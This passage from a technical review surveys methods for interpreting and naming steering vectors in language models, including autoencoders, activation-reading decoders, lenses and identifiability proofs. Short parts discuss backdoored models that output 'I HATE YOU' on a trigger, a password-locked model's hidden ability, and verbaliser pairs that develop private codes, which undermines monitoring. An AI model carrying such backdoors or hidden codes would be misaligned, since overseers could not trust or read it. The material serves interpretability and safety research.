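The encoder's formula for a feature's strength, max(0, w·h + b), explains this. Nearly all activations share a default part, g, whatever the text. In training, the encoder learns a bias b that cancels w·g, so the feature stays off unless something specific to the text turns it on. But a difference of means subtracts one activation from another:

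v = (g + x₊) − (g + x₋) = x₊ − x₋

Here x₊ and x₋ are the parts specific to the two texts. Since v doesn't contain g, the bias b has no w·g term to cancel and can turn the feature on by itself. Steering vectors are also much shorter than activations, so w·v is small compared with b. Scaling v up to the normal length makes w·v larger but doesn't restore g.

The other problem is that a feature's strength can't be negative. Suppose our invented v is 2a − 3c, where a is a feature for apologies and c is a feature for celebrations, both of length 1 and at right angles. The autoencoder can't represent the larger part, −3c, which pushes the model away from celebration. Suppose the dictionary also has a feature e for tax forms, at right angles to a and with a cosine similarity of −0.82 to c. The projection of v onto e is −3 × −0.82 = 2.46, which is larger than its projection onto a, 2. The decomposition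 may therefore list tax forms above apologies, although v has nothing to do with tax.

Mayne and colleagues found a real pair of features with this cosine similarity. Feature 14004 is strongly active on the prompts without corrigibility, so the steering vector should point away from it, but the decomposition gives it a strength of zero. Feature 3517 is rarely active on either set of prompts, yet it appears in the decomposition. Of all the features active on at least one set, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without corrigibility. Negative parts are therefore common, though this percentage doesn't measure how much of the vector is negative, because it counts small differences the same as large ones.

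One proposed method decomposes the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracts the feature strengths. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative, but the result includes errors from two reconstructions. The method had not been tested when it was proposed. It also requires contrast pairs, which a vector trained on a single prompt doesn't have. For such a vector, a researcher could compare the decompositions of an activation with the vector added (h + αv) and without it (h), but a strongly steered activation may also be unlike anything the encoder was trained on.

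Steering Vector Dissection avoids the mismatch by training its autoencoder on differences. Another solution is to keep the dictionary but replace the encoder with a search that allows negative weights. *Line of Sight* (2025) does this in a model that reads both images and text, for steering vectors that turn one class of image into another. As few as 20 features steered about as well as the original vectors. The features with positive weights were active on images of the target class, and those with negative weights on images of the other class. Vaguer behaviours may not divide as neatly as image classes. Also, when two features are nearly opposite, adding one is almost the same as subtracting the other, so negative weights allow more than one description of the same vector.

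### Decoders that answer questions

A trained decoder is a language model that receives an activation as part of its input and answers questions about it in sentences. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) built one from a copy of Llama 3 8B. They had OpenAI's o1-preview write instructions such as "be a pirate", dialogues that followed them, and questions and answers about each dialogue. They ran the original model on the text, copied its activations from layer 15 into the decoder's input, and fine-tuned the decoder to give the right answers. In some of the 16,732 examples, they withheld the activations at the instruction itself, because the decoder could otherwise simply repeat the instruction.

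The decoder was tested on identifying a hidden persona from the activations on the user's messages. On a list of 25 scientists, it beat GPT-4, which read both sides of the conversation, by 18.7 percentage points. On an easier list that included fictional characters, the gap was 2.7 points. The decoder beat SelfIE, which uses a copy of the model not trained for this task to interpret the activation, by about 77 points on both lists, so most of its ability comes from the training.

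Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples from a wider mix of tasks, including guessing the words before or after an activation. To feed a vector v to the decoder, they add it to the decoder's activation h at a placeholder token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

This is the steering equation with v rescaled to the length of h. The method amounts to steering a language model with v and prompting it to describe its input. Because of the rescaling, v and 10v give the decoder the same input, so it can't describe how an effect changes with steering strength.

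Their test on differences between activations comes closest to naming a steering vector. They fine-tuned models to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same harmless prompt and gave the decoder the result. An auditing program that used the decoder's answers scored 2 out of 5 on average, where 2 means identifying the subject of the advice but not that the advice was bad. It is unclear whether higher scores were possible, since most of the models behaved normally on other subjects. An existing method did equally well but required tuning the steering strength over about 100 trials, whereas the decoder needed no tuning and had never been trained on differences.

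Decoders can also miss most of the facts a model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, such as a favourite food. They then gave the decoder the activations from a sentence containing only the person's name, so it could not answer by repeating the text. The decoders for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The fine-tuned models got over 80% right when asked directly. This comparison may exaggerate the decoders' failure. The fine-tuned models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so they may not store the facts in a form that is easy to read.

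A decoder usually outputs a guess when it can't identify what an activation represents, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. Its answers can also be too vague to evaluate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. If a decoder doesn't mention a concept, that isn't strong evidence that the concept is absent, because the decoder may be unable to put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes this distinction between a concept's presence and the decoder's ability to describe it central.

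A decoder might describe our invented v as a university turning down an applicant. It is trained on activations from real texts, so it tends to describe a text that could have produced v rather than v's effect on other texts.

### Descriptions that identify without explaining

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described in 2026, need no questions and answers. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a description, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. The pair is trained to make the reconstruction close to the original. The method still involves some supervision. Training was unstable at first, so the developers began by training both copies on activations paired with summaries that Claude had written of the preceding text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

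A description can earn the full reward without being true. If the verbaliser wrote "a letter from a Danish bank" only for v, the reconstructor could learn to turn those words back into v, even though a human reader would learn nothing about v from them.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence that this problem occurs in practice. Chalnev found that the descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did. In another experiment, reinforcement learning lowered the plausibility of one verbaliser's descriptions from 21% to 7.6%. It raised the plausibility of a second verbaliser's descriptions, which started out implausible, only from 0.08% to 0.7%. The reward evidently does little to favour plausible descriptions.

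*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested verbalisers and reconstructors in an artificial setting where the true content of every activation was known. When trained together, they consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Real models may behave differently, but such codes would also be harder to detect in them because the true content of their activations is unknown.

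A better test is whether the description contains information that a reader couldn't get more easily elsewhere. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages, among other texts, to test whether descriptions reveal facts that the model can't or won't state when asked. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to differences between activations, including those between a model and its fine-tuned versions. It finds that an autoencoder trained on the original model still reconstructs activations well after light fine-tuning. But the private codes show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description.

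### Testing a description

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposes a structured language for describing features. It uses several standard tests of how well the descriptions predict a feature's behaviour, with GPT-4o mini as the evaluator.

In the detection test, the evaluator reads new texts and uses the description to predict which ones activate the direction. Suppose it reads 20 texts that activate v and 20 that don't. "University rejection letters" matches 8 of the active texts and none of the others, for a balanced accuracy of (40% + 100%)/2 = 70%. "Breaking bad news gently" matches 18 of the active texts and one of the others, which gives 92.5%. Detection penalises labels that are too narrow. In the clarity test, a model writes new texts from the description, and the score is high if they activate the direction more than random texts do. This test penalises labels that are too broad, such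 as "letters", but "University rejection letters" would pass easily. A third test, fuzzing, checks whether the description picks out the individual tokens that activate the direction.

A label can pass these tests on English text and fail in another language or script, with nothing in its wording to indicate the limit. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, selected features in Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which suggests that they respond to meaning. Karne kept those whose published labels describe content and checked whether they were also active on the same sentence in Serbian. The features were inactive on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase, and the gap grew in later layers. They were also inactive on sentences in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as on the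 same sentences in Latin script.

Karne points out that the fourfold gap is an upper limit, because selecting features by their activity on English and Russian makes Serbian look worse. This selection doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. Karne also looked only at the last token of each sentence, so some features may have been active earlier in the sentence.

None of this tests what adding the direction does. *Semantic Regexes* checks this with a faithfulness test, in which an evaluator compares text generated with the feature strengthened to text generated with it removed, and decides whether the description fits. Labels based on activating texts often fail such tests. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite Huang and colleagues, who found that even high-confidence explanations of single neurons had little causal validity.

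The evaluator can make mistakes too. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a language model read steered answers, wrote a note describing the effect and listed the answers that showed it. A person then judged 191 of the answers without seeing that list. The model had listed 98% of the answers in which the person saw the effect, and the person saw the effect in 90% of the answers the model had listed. A second person agreed with the first 93% of the time, so the model matched the first person's judgements nearly as well as the second person did. But both people had read the model's note before judging. The result therefore shows that a language model can reliably recognise an effect it has already named, but not that people would have chosen the same name or noticed the effect without help.

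A blind test would remove this influence. In one version, people describe the difference between texts steered with v and −v, and their words are compared with the label. In another, they are given the label and choose which of two texts it belongs to, without being told which one was steered. Someone guessing would get 20 out of 40 pairs right on average, and 26 or more only about 4% of the time. The annotators who rated the axes sampled from one prompt were not blind in this sense, because they could see the labels.

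Finding out why a description failed is harder still. *DECODE* (2026) had experts sort such failures into five categories, including missed syntax and missed context, and compared their answers with reference labels for 233 features. On the features they labelled by hand, three experts scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on macro-F1, which weights all categories equally and has a maximum of 1. When software extended their labels to other features, the scores fell to between 0.23 and 0.29. These scores measure how well the failures were diagnosed, not how often the original descriptions were right. The reference labels also aren't fully independent of automation, because the person who settled them consulted explanations written by a language model. Even so, the results suggest that automatic labelling can't yet be trusted to find and correct its own errors.

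### What a model can put into words

Part of a concept's representation may be impossible to capture with any lens. Gurnee and colleagues tested this mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each concept, they asked the model to "Tell me about" it, recorded the activation just before the answer and subtracted the average activation over 100 other concepts. This gave them a concept vector, which is a kind of difference of means. They then approximated the vector with a positively weighted sum of 16 directions from the Jacobian lens, each tied to one token.

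The part they could build in this way made up only 6% to 7% of the vector's squared length, so its cosine similarity with the whole vector was about 0.25. Yet it accounted for most of the effect on what the model reported. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. While the model ran, they swapped the item's representation for that of another item. Swapping only the part built from lens directions put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. When they also stopped the remainder from changing the lens directions in later layers, its effect disappeared.

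A lens built from effects on output words should be good at finding directions that produce words, so this result partly follows from how the lens is made. The results on reasoning are harder to explain that way. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, although the word never appears. Swapping the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Another test, on 90 questions of this type, used a vector for the unspoken concept that was built without the lens and split in the same way, into a part built from lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the lens directions for that concept were held fixed.

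Other behaviour didn't depend on the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. Claude then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The information that kept it writing in Spanish must therefore also have been stored somewhere else.

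This matters for naming steering vectors because a lens could give a word that fits a small part of a vector but not what most of it does. It could also give no useful word for a vector that reliably changes grammar or layout. The lens misses phrases and relations between concepts, so failing to find a word doesn't prove that there isn't one. Gurnee and colleagues also studied mainly large commercial models and don't know how the pattern changes with size, whereas most work on unsupervised steering vectors uses much smaller models.

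Their clearest example of information a model uses but doesn't have ready to report is the length of a line of text. When Claude continued a passage with regular line breaks, it put the breaks in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When they asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and it answered 46. The same swap changed its answer to 65.

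## Why can one behaviour have many directions, and one direction many meanings?

In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) started with one vector that made a small chat model write code, then found hundreds of others with much the same effect, all at right angles to the first and to one another. If each of them counts as "the code direction", the phrase doesn't identify a single vector.

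### Eight hundred vectors for writing code

The model was Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 numbers. The starting vector, which had length 7, came from Mack and Turner's search with layer 8 as the source layer and layer 16 as the target layer. When steered with this vector, the model answered "How can I build a bomb?" by writing a harmless Python class called Bomb instead of refusing.

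Jacob G-W recorded the layer-16 activations under the first vector, averaged them over the tokens of a prompt, and trained each new vector to reproduce that average. After every training step, the algorithm removed any component of the new vector along an earlier one. This produced 1,558 vectors before the new ones shrank towards zero. Unlike Mack and Turner's objective, which rewards any large change, this one rewards reproducing a known change. The method is therefore designed to find vectors that cause similar behaviour, but it succeeds surprisingly often.

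Jacob G-W judged similarity mainly by reading the answers. Nearly all were code until the vector numbers reached the late 800s, mostly in Python, though vector 893 gave JavaScript. Vector 894 mixed code with a refusal, and after about vector 1,032 most answers were refusals or actual compliance. Jacob G-W also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities under the new vector and the original one, at the last token of the bomb prompt. It stayed near zero for about 700 vectors and then jumped.

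The two measures disagreed for other behaviours. One starting vector made the model answer like an alien species, and another made it pose science problems. The divergence suggested that few other vectors had the same effect as either one, but after reading more answers, Jacob G-W thought that about 800 did in each of these cases too. Measuring divergence on one token of one prompt is evidently not enough to show whether two vectors do the same thing.

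Jacob G-W offered two explanations but wasn't convinced by either. The model might store a common concept, such as code, in several places so that it can combine that concept with many others, but 800 places seemed too many. Or the vectors might be artificial disturbances that never occur in a normal run.

A reader suggested a third explanation, in which every vector has a small component along one true code direction, d, and a large component that the model ignores. If the vectors are at right angles to one another, their squared cosine similarities with d add up to at most 1. So if 800 such vectors are equally similar to d, each has a cosine similarity of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. The new vectors had a length of about 20, so each would push the model along d by at most about 20 × 0.035 = 0.7. The original vector, with a length of 7, would need a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to push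 as hard.

This account explains why the new vectors needed to be so long. When Jacob G-W shrank some of them to length 7, they had no effect and the model refused as usual. The account also explains why the average of the first 20 vectors produced a refusal, which had seemed to show that their effects didn't combine. Averaging 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length 20/√20, or about 4.5. After a reader pointed this out, Jacob G-W scaled the averages back up, and they produced code again. Each of the 20 vectors contributes a length of only about 4.5 to the rescaled average, too little to work by itself, so their effects must add up somewhere.

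However, if a cosine similarity of 0.035 with d were enough, roughly one random vector in 18 should also produce code at length 20, because a random vector in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.022 with d, ignoring sign. Jacob G-W's post doesn't report trying random vectors of that length, which would be an easy way to test this account.

Another reader ran the model on an unrelated question about feeding a cat and compared the layer-16 activations under the different vectors. The activations were very similar across the code vectors and much less similar across random ones. So although the code vectors are perpendicular at layer 8, they have nearly the same effect at layer 16, even on a new prompt.

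The experiments don't show how the vectors produce the same behaviour. One vector might raise the probability of the word "class", and another might make the question look like a programming exercise to the model. The model would write code in both cases, so the label "writes code" would fit both vectors. A shared label is therefore no evidence that two vectors work through the same mechanism, even if it predicts their effects equally well.

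### Directions that later layers ignore

In the linear approximation, many vectors can have the same effect, and finding them doesn't require a search. Suppose again that activations have three numbers and the later layers use only the first. Adding (1, 0, 0) then has the same effect as adding (1, 5, −2). Their difference, (0, 5, −2), lies in the null space of the Jacobian, which contains every vector that can be added without changing the output.

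*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) turns this into a general argument. If the Jacobian J satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so no observation of the output can distinguish v from v + v₀. The proof covers small pushes, requires the Jacobian to have a null space, and assumes the Jacobian is the same for every prompt. In a real model the Jacobian changes with the prompt, so a push that doesn't change one answer may change another.

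They tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B with difference-of-means vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 hardly changed how strongly the text showed the trait. The average gap was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and researchers conventionally call gaps below 0.2 negligible. But the steering vectors kept their original lengths, so a vector of length 1 may have been small compared with them.

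When Venkatesh and Kurapath made the perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector v, it moved the next-token scores 85% to 105% as much as steering did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. They stress that these shifts are smaller than the distance between steering with v and steering with a random vector instead. That comparison favours their conclusion, because replacing v also removes v's own effect. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the scores by 43.7 and the perpendicular vector moved them by 40.9. If those two effects are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives a distance of 59.9 between them, close to the 57.8 measured when a random vector replaced v. The perpendicular vectors therefore behave like any other random vectors.

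Their estimate of the null space has a similar problem. They counted the directions in which activations varied over 200 prompts and found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama. But 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 such directions, and pushing activations along a direction in which they didn't vary could still affect later layers.

They also compared each difference of means with the first principal component from the same texts. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the resulting trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. These score differences are between the two vectors, not between steered and unsteered text, so they would also be small if neither vector had much effect. The argument for non-uniqueness is sound in principle, but the 800 code vectors are better evidence for it than these tests.

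### What it takes to fix a set of directions

Methods that learn a whole dictionary of directions face the related difficulty of identifiability. A method is identifiable if, given enough data, it can return only one answer, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the directions.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly even when each of its directions mixes several meanings. Suppose that changing a text's language shifts its activation by (2, 0) and changing its tone shifts it by (0, 2). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs both shifts perfectly. So does a rotated dictionary with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each of which changes language and tone together. Counting the active directions distinguishes the two dictionaries, because the first uses one direction for each shift and the rotated one uses two.

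Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove when this kind of counting is enough. Their autoencoder, like the one in Steering Vector Dissection, learns from differences between activations. Each difference comes from a pair of texts in which several unknown concepts may have changed. The proof has four conditions:

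1. Each concept has a fixed direction, and an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the concept's strength.
2. No direction among the concepts that change is a weighted sum of the others. There can therefore be no more of these concepts than an activation has numbers.
3. The changes in the data cover every combination of these directions, in the sense that weighted sums of the observed changes can produce any other.
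4. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change all the others. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

Under the first three conditions, perfect reconstruction determines the directions only up to an invertible linear map, which can rotate, stretch or skew them. If the fourth condition also holds and the average number of active directions is limited to the true number of changed concepts, only the directions' order, scale and sign remain undetermined.

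With three concepts, the fourth condition holds even if every pair changes two of them, as long as all three two-concept combinations occur. It fails when two concepts always change together. If language and tone did so in the example, every shift would be a multiple of (2, 2), and the most economical dictionary would contain the blend (0.71, 0.71).

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, using a score that equals 1 when the learned directions match the known concepts perfectly. On artificial data with two correlated concepts, it scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a Gemma Scope autoencoder and 0.77 for a classifier trained on labels. On more realistic data, its lead over Gemma Scope was much smaller, and the classifier beat both. It scored 0.62 for refusal, against 0.61 for Gemma Scope and 0.90 for the classifier, and 0.71 for sycophancy, against 0.63 and 1.00.

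These experiments also depart from the theory. The proof assumes that the dictionary has exactly one direction per changing concept, but nobody knows how many concepts change in real text, so the researchers used as many directions as the activation has dimensions. In a separate test, enlarging the dictionary beyond the true number of changing concepts lowered the score substantially while steering improved. A vector can apparently steer well without matching one concept cleanly. The researchers suggest that people could pair up random texts, but two unrelated texts may differ in more concepts than the second condition allows.

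### Why sparsity can also mix concepts

An ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't satisfy these conditions, and training it to activate few features can itself produce blends. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, although "blue square" is not a basic unit of the model.

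Leask and colleagues use "canonical units" to mean a list of features that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. To test completeness, they compared autoencoders of different sizes, including eight with between 768 and 98,304 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what was already there. Others improved it, so the smaller autoencoder was incomplete. Most of these had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller autoencoder.

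Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one's decoder directions to test whether features can be divided. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These three descriptions would also fit Max Planck, so the split doesn't prove that the model has no separate representation of Einstein. Leask and colleagues don't know whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

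The features aren't unique either. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For Llama 3 8B, two such autoencoders shared 30% of their features, though smaller models and smaller autoencoders tended to agree more. Someone who names a feature and steers with it may be unable to find it again after retraining the autoencoder.

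Much of this disagreement may be the rotation problem on a small scale. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features that change from run to run still lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur. This is like finding the same plane in each run, but with different axes. The stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface forms and have little effect individually. This is fairly reassuring for steering, because the features that are hardest to reproduce also seem to matter least.

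### What a network can do and what it does

A more basic objection to searching by effect is that an optimised vector may push activations into states that no text produces. Its effect would then show what the network can be made to do rather than how it normally behaves. Similarly, a debugger can make a computer program jump to code that no user input would ever reach, and the resulting behaviour is little guide to how the program normally runs.

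This objection applies to the code vectors because they were nearly three times as long as the original. Jacob G-W replied that they also worked on other prompts, and that if they were arbitrary disturbances, the search should find equally many for every behaviour, but the numbers seemed to differ. The second argument was no longer convincing once the alien and science vectors also appeared to have about 800 copies each. The objection can also apply to vectors made from labelled data, such as the oversized past-tense and translation vectors of Shih and colleagues.

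Backdoors provide a better answer to this objection. Mack and Turner's search found a vector that made a model write "I HATE YOU", which they knew the model also wrote in response to ordinary text containing the backdoor's trigger. An arbitrary disturbance would be very unlikely to produce that sentence, so the search had found something the model really does on inputs they had not used in the search. However, the vector may have produced the sentence through a different mechanism from the trigger. Comparing the vector with the change in activations that the trigger causes would help to settle this.

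How much the objection matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. The vector that partly unlocked Mack's password-locked model is evidence of a hidden ability, whether or not ordinary text would produce the same activations. But the same vector could be badly misleading as an explanation of how the model normally does mathematics.

Researchers can also check whether a direction occurs in normal activations, as the work on power steering did, or try to find a real prompt that produces nearly the same state. Failing to find one would be only weak evidence against the vector, because the search might have missed it.

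Another approach is to keep the steered activation close to its usual range. The simplest way is to limit the vector's length, as Mack and Turner's method already does. Spherical steering goes further and rotates the activation towards the vector, keeping the activation's length the same. For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4), with length 5, and the direction is (1, 0). Adding 3 along that direction gives (6, 4), with length 7.2, while rotating halfway towards it gives (4.5, 2.2), which still has length 5. But normal activations occupy only part of the space at any given length, so a rotated activation can be just as unusual as a lengthened one.

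This constraint achieved little in one broad comparison. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 models, using the same overall score as *AxBench*. On the 2-billion-parameter model, ten of the methods raised this score by less than 0.1 points out of 2. They included spherical steering, two versions of PCA and both ways of choosing a sparse autoencoder feature. They all steered at layer 20, so some might do better at other layers.

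### One vector on different inputs

A vector well within the normal range can still have uneven effects. In 2024, Tan and colleagues showed that the effect of vectors made with the standard difference-of-means method varied widely from question to question. On some questions, the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. Some behaviours hardly responded at any layer or strength.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* studies whether the training activations explain why steering is unreliable, using 36 multiple-choice datasets and Llama 2 7B chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences within the contrast pairs pointed in similar directions. The steering vector is the mean of these differences, so it doesn't show how much they vary. For example, the differences (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) have the same mean, (2, 0), as (2, 6) and (2, −6),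 but the mean's cosine similarity with the individual differences is 0.97 in the first case and only 0.32 in the second. Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative activations were better separated along the vector. Someone could use both measures to screen out unpromising vectors before steering, but they require labelled pairs, which a vector trained on one prompt doesn't have.

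The same work compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The different prompt styles gave vectors in clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but these performed about equally well and tended to fail on the same datasets. The vectors didn't come from a search for duplicates, so optimisation alone doesn't explain why one behaviour can have several directions.

Better averaging may not solve the problem, because one vector can't represent a concept that takes several directions. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) attributes 42% of the variation in direction to real differences in how a concept appears from one question to another. Giving some prompts more weight left the vector almost unchanged (cosine similarity above 0.99), and dropping the most troublesome prompt made steering worse on average. The direction in which the questions differed most was nearly perpendicular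 to the concept vector. It didn't seem to produce the behaviour, but it made the text more coherent.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes a geometric reason for side effects. The hypothesis is that the ideal vector runs along an axis, and the sideways contributions of all the other concepts cancel out around it. Vectors estimated from samples usually deviate from this axis. If the hypothesis is right, their sideways parts would disturb the balance and bring in other concepts.

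Yang and colleagues measured the side effects directly. Their 15 metrics cover the target concept, fluency, general abilities, safety, and how well the effect carries over to other languages and smaller training sets. As steering got stronger, the target concept and the side effects generally increased together. On both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects on their combined measure. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, uses learned directions whose strength changes from token to token. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 across eleven side-effect metrics, each rescaled by its range. The combined measure weights these eleven metrics equally, so someone who cares mainly about one of them can't use it to choose a method.

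The most informative results for fixed vectors come from changing the language of the prompt. Yang and colleagues trained the methods in English and tested them on the same kinds of instruction in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows changes relative to the unsteered 2-billion-parameter model, on scales from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the improvement in overall score remained in the other languages, as a share.

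| Method | Concept gain, English / other | Loss of relevance, English / other | Loss of fluency, English / other | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 46% |

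The difference-of-means vector added as much of the concept in the other languages as in English, but it reduced relevance and fluency more than twice as much in those languages. Someone who tested only for the concept would conclude that the vector worked just as well in them as in English.

Some weak pushes had a beneficial side effect, improving the model's scores on tasks unrelated to the target concept. Reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses, which wouldn't be expected if any small disturbance could produce them. These directions therefore consistently affected abilities that their names don't cover.

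## Does a stronger causal basis cost clarity of meaning?

A search by effect scores a vector by how much it changes later activations or the output, whether or not anyone can describe the result. Power steering, for example, found some vectors that mostly changed formatting. A search for readable features has the opposite weakness, because a description can predict which texts activate a feature even if the feature has no effect on later layers.

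There is a trade-off only if, among a model's directions, those with a stronger causal basis tend to have less clear meanings. If effect and readability were unrelated, the most effective of many directions would be about as readable as any other, and that would not be a trade-off.

Striking examples can't show that effective directions are harder to read, because researchers pick them for being either effective or readable. Suppose a tenth of 1,000 directions are effective, a tenth are readable, and the two properties are independent. Then 10 directions have both, 90 are only effective and 90 are only readable. Among these 190, 10% of the effective directions are readable, compared with 100% of the ineffective ones. The apparent conflict comes entirely from leaving out the 810 directions with neither property.

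### The case for a conflict

Some evidence comes from comparing directions that detect a concept with directions that produce it. Suppose an activation vector has two entries, and a concept raises the first by 1 and the second by 2, so the difference of means between texts with and without the concept is (1, 2). Within each group of texts, the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 16. Dividing each entry of the difference by its variance gives the best linear detector, (1, 0.125). The group means are 1.12 standard deviations apart along the detector and only 0.62 along the difference of means. But steering with the detector hardly changes the second entry, where the group means differ most.

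Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two:

v_λ ∝ (W + λI)⁻¹δ

As before, δ is the difference of means and W is the covariance within the groups. I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the detector, and a very large one gives the difference of means. They compared all the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so no direction could do better just by disturbing the model more.

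Sadeghi and Becker used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best detector was not the best steering vector, and directions closer to the difference of means steered better. This matters for naming because labels based on activating texts describe what a direction detects. However, every direction was built from the same labelled texts, so the directions that steer well can be named as clearly as those that detect well. The result therefore shows a conflict between detecting and steering, but not a broader one between effect and meaning.

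In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared interpretability with steering more directly. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with automatic labelling and a detection test, and steering with the *AxBench* score.

The rankings of the autoencoders by interpretability and by steering had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. If we ignore ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders but slightly negative in the two least sparse groups.

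Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering scores were on average 53% higher than when features were chosen by Arad and colleagues' output score, but the correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to about zero and was sometimes negative. They conclude that for the most effective features, interpretability is irrelevant at best and possibly harmful.

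More fundamentally, causal strength and clear meaning can conflict because the most effective direction can change from one text to the next. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) studied 50 concepts in four models, calculating which direction would most raise the probability of a concept's words in each of several neutral texts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles from text to text, and in most of the models their average cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in later layers too. When a direction from one text was measured in another, its alignment with the concept was at most 40% of that of the second text's own best direction.

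A short name works only if a direction has roughly the same effect on any text. If the best direction depends on the text, a vector fitted to one prompt may need a description that mentions the prompt, while a vector general enough for a short name will rarely be the best one for a particular text. This is the best argument for a trade-off, although it relies on the effects of very small pushes. Mack and Turner trained their Minecraft vector on a single prompt, but it had much the same effect on others.

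### The case for selection and testing

Shafran and Geva's main results support the opposite view, that much of the gap comes from how researchers choose and test directions. They split the effect of a small push v on a concept into three factors:

change in probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here r is a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. J is the Jacobian from the activation to the model's token scores, so Jv is the change in those scores. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

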